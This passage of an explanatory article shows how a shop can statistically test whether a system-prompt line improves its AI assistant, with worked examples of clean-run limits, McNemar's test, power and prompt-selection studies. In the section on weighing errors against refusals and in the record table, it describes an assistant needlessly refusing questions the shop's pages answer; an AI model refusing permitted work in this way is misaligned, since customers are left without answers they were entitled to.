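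The shop has to repeat the test when the model changes. It may not notice the change, because providers sometimes update a model without renaming it. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Repeating the test after a model update requires running the prompt both with and without the instruction. If the assistant still gets 9% of answers wrong with the instruction, the instruction may still be working, or the new model may get 9% wrong without it.

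### What a clean record proves

Some teams skip the comparison and just check whether a series of answers looks good. One practitioner interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) described trying roughly 100 queries and said, "if results looked good, we locked in the system prompt".

Such a run does limit how high the error rate can be, but less than people might expect. If the assistant gets a share p of all questions wrong and the shop picks 20 at random, the chance that all 20 answers are right is (1 − p)²⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the error rate that would leave only a 5% chance of a clean run:

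(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

Twenty good answers in a row are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. In the first section's example, the assistant was wrong 12% of the time and the new line did nothing, yet about 8% of 20-answer tests would still show no errors.

| Good answers in a row | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
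| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing three by the number of answers gives nearly the same limits. Commey reports a real case in which a small model, Qwen 2.5, passed all 30 tests of extracting data in a strict format. The 95% interval for this perfect score still reaches down to 88.6%. (That allows slightly more errors than the table does because Commey used a two-sided interval.)

The limits hold only for questions like the ones in the sample. Twenty questions that an employee made up are weak evidence of what customers ask, and asking one question 20 times provides no evidence about other questions. A test with no failures also can't replace a comparison with the old prompt.

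### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The shop asks 400 questions with the old prompt and gets 48 wrong answers (12%). With the new line, it gets 36 (9%).

| | No error with new line | Error with new line |
|---|---|---|
| **No error with old prompt** | 334 | 18 |
| **Error with old prompt** | 30 | 18 |

The line fixed 30 errors and introduced 18. The other 352 questions had the same result both times, so they don't help to decide which prompt is better. If the line made no difference, each of the 48 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. About 24 would then be fixes, with a standard deviation of √48 ÷ 2, or about 3.5. The actual number, 30, is 1.73 standard deviations higher. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results of this kind, uses the square of that distance, which is easier to calculate as

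(30 − 18)² ÷ (30 + 18) = 144 ÷ 48 = 3.0

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.4 percentage points worse to 6.4 points better.

With 1,600 questions in the same proportions, the line would fix 120 errors and introduce 72. The statistic would be 48² ÷ 192 = 12, with a p-value of about 0.0005. The improvement would still be three percentage points, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation for it.

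The shop could have worked out beforehand that 400 questions weren't enough. If a line really reduces errors from 12% to 9% in this pattern, a test of that size will reach p < 0.05 only about 41% of the time. Statisticians call this probability the test's power and usually aim for 80%, which would take about 1,040 questions here. If the shop used separate groups of questions for the old and new prompts, it would need about 1,630 in each. Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer. Khatri estimates 120 to 200 tasks for a ten-point difference.

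Pairing helps because questions vary in difficulty, and a separate group might happen to contain more of the hard ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends analysing the differences question by question. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated the smallest statistically significant difference on a test of 164 programming problems when a model solves about half of them.

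| Analysis | One answer per problem | Several answers averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

These figures are for typical pairs of models. Wang expects larger gains when the two systems are more alike, which should often be true of one model with two slightly different prompts.

Asking each question many times can't make up for having too few questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on similar questions in general. If the shop asked its 400 questions fifty times each, it would know very precisely how the assistant does on those 400, but it would still be unsure how well the assistant would answer next month's customers.

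### Weighing errors against refusals

In the same invented test, needless refusals rise from 2% to 8%, or from 8 questions to 32. The shop has exchanged 12 errors for 24 refusals, and the number of right responses has fallen from 344 to 332. The line is worth having only if

12 × cost of an error > 24 × cost of a refusal

so an error has to cost more than twice as much as a refusal. If a customer who gets no answer phones the shop, that might take £3 of an employee's time. A false guarantee term might cost £20 in refunds and complaints. The line then saves £240 and costs £72. But if the questions are about the colour of the box and an error costs £1, it saves £12 and still costs £72. The shop might use the line only for questions about guarantees, provided its software can recognise them.

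The factor of two is uncertain because the reduction in errors is uncertain. If the line actually prevents errors on only one question in a hundred, and the rise in refusals stays the same, an error would have to be more than six times as harmful as a refusal to justify the line.

### Choosing a prompt by measurement

An organisation can also write several prompts, test them all and keep the best. Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, used two models to identify three things in people's writing: gratitude, positive change after a bad experience, and sweeping negative beliefs. They wrote several versions of each part of the prompt, such as the definition and the detailed guidance, and randomly combined them into 50 prompts for each task. They compared the models' decisions with those of human readers.

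They scored the prompts with F1, which combines precision and recall. In a task like this, precision is the share of the model's positive decisions that are right, and recall is the share of all true cases that it finds. If 100 texts express gratitude and the model picks out 80 texts, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75 and its recall is 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.90 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

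The table shows the F1 scores of the worst and best prompts. A perfect F1 score is 1, and a model needs both high precision and high recall to score well. The researchers picked these prompts using one third of the texts and measured them on another third, so the gaps aren't just the result of picking lucky scores.

| Task | GPT-5.4, worst | GPT-5.4, best | Llama 3.3, worst | Llama 3.3, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
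| Gratitude | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Positive change | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Negative beliefs | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Anglin and colleagues report an average gain of 0.17 from the worst of 50 prompts to the best, though it is nearer 0.16 based on the scores in the table. Most organisations would gain less, because few start with the worst prompt. The best prompt scored higher than the middle one in five of the six cases, but the difference was significant in only two.

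The general techniques had much smaller effects. The worst prompts never improved significantly when the researchers added an expert role, explanations or a request to reason first. Adding such techniques to the best prompts, which by then included well-chosen examples, had an average effect close to zero. With about 270 texts per task, the study could have missed small benefits.

The researchers also looked at 71 separate pieces of wording. Only three raised both precision and recall, and only by 0.01. Most raised one and lowered the other by a similar amount. One, which excluded negative statements about particular people, raised precision by 0.11 and lowered recall by 0.13. The best prompts therefore did better by balancing precision and recall, much as the shop has to balance errors against refusals.

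A rule can also help with one task and harm another. Commey added the same generic rules to prompts for several tasks. With Qwen 2.5, passes on data extraction rose from 4 out of 30 to 22, but passes on questions that required a cited answer from a supplied text fell from 26 to 9. Another small model, Llama 3, improved from 19 to 22 on the same questions. The scoring program checked only for citation marks and expected words, so the drop doesn't prove that the answers became less accurate. But a company that tested the rules only on data extraction would have adopted them and probably broken its citations.

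### Labels for the strength of evidence

Few organisations can test every instruction, so they need a way to record how much they know about each one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* has a catalogue of 206 entries on running coding agents, 13 of which are only leads for further research. It sorts the evidence into four groups:

- **strong:** a controlled comparison, or a similarly specific measurement, of the claim itself
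- **directional:** support for a mechanism or the direction of an effect, but not for the full recommendation or its size
- **corroborating:** case reports and practitioners' accounts
- **null or conflicting:** a result that failed to show the expected effect or that limits another claim

The labels apply to specific claims, and several directional findings don't combine to make a strong one. The shop's instruction starts with corroborating evidence at best, because one employee saw one good answer. The test with 400 questions would make the evidence directional. A test with 1,600 could make it strong, but only for that model and that kind of question.

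Jarmak made the final decision on every label, and nobody has measured whether other people would agree. The guide notes this and includes a sample of 20 practices with their labels hidden so that others can check. Jarmak also ranked 52 practices by urgency and found practically no correlation (−0.004) between rank and having any strong evidence. But some urgent measures don't need a trial. A company can see why its backups shouldn't share a login with the system they protect, even if nobody has counted how often shared logins cause losses.

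### Cost, rare failures and other objections

Testing can be inexpensive. If the shop asks its 400 questions with the old prompt, with the new line and with a neutral sentence, it gets 1,200 answers. At Commey's rough prices, a language model could score them for $12 to $60, while people would cost $1,200 or more. Finding the right answers to the 400 questions takes longer, but the shop can reuse them in every later test. When the damage is large, even a small test is much better than none. Commey needed only 30 questions to find the loss of citations.

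Rare failures are a more serious difficulty. If a line reduces a failure from one answer in 200 to one in 400, the shop would need about 9,400 questions in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It can instead write questions that provoke the failure, such as 100 different ways of asking whether a kettle with a damaged cord is safe. If the assistant says yes to 20 of them without the line and two with it, the line clearly helps with such questions, though the test doesn't measure how often customers ask them. Even two dangerous answers may be too many, in which case the shop should have its software send a person every question about damage.

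Models change so often that a test result may soon be out of date. But the organisation can reuse the questions and the scoring rule, and repeating the test takes only hours.

The objection that evaluations are too narrow is the hardest to answer, since even Anthropic's weeks of testing missed the damage from its length limit. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026 for organisations that test language models, including those that only use them in their products. According to Smith's summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), automated tests work best on structured tasks with verifiable answers, and less well on subjective or changing ones. The draft advises organisations to report the uncertainty of their results and not to generalise beyond what a test covered. Princeton University researchers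 responded in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) with their findings on the reliability of agents, which an average score can hide.

In August, NIST (2026) announced another draft, a framework that organisations can adapt to assess the real-world effects of their own AI systems. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more detail on running a test, but it doesn't cover how to build one or interpret the results, which a shop like this one would most need to know.

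The shop can broaden its test by including tasks that the instruction isn't supposed to affect, reading some of the answers in full and adding a new question whenever a customer reports a new kind of error. The test will still miss faults that nobody has thought to look for, which is a reason to release the instruction gradually and keep listening to complaints. It is still worth running because it can rule out the faults it covers.

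### When an untested line is acceptable

Some instructions don't need a test. If the shop writes "Give prices in pounds" and the assistant gives them in euros, customers will notice at once and the harm is small. An emergency can also justify an untested instruction, as when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt while it prepared to restore the earlier model. In both cases the instruction is easy to remove, and the organisation doesn't rely on it to prevent a serious error that nobody would notice.

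An untested line shouldn't be a reason to remove another protection, such as a person's approval of refunds. Nor should the shop tell customers or regulators that the line prevents false answers. If it keeps the line anyway, it can record what it knows. This entry is also invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "State only facts you are sure of" |
| Failure it should reduce | False guarantee terms |
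| Reason for adding it | One wrong answer about a kettle, 3 November 2026 |
| Evidence | Untested; one right answer after the change |
| Model | Name and exact version |
| Other protection | Staff check the term before they reject a claim |
| Possible harm | Refusals of questions that the shop's pages answer |
| Owner | The employee responsible for the assistant |
| Review | 1 February 2027, or earlier if the model changes |

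The entry takes a few minutes to write. It records information that most of the commit messages in Tafreshipour and colleagues' study lacked, including which failure a later employee should test for. On the review date, the owner either runs the test or writes down why the shop should keep the line untested.
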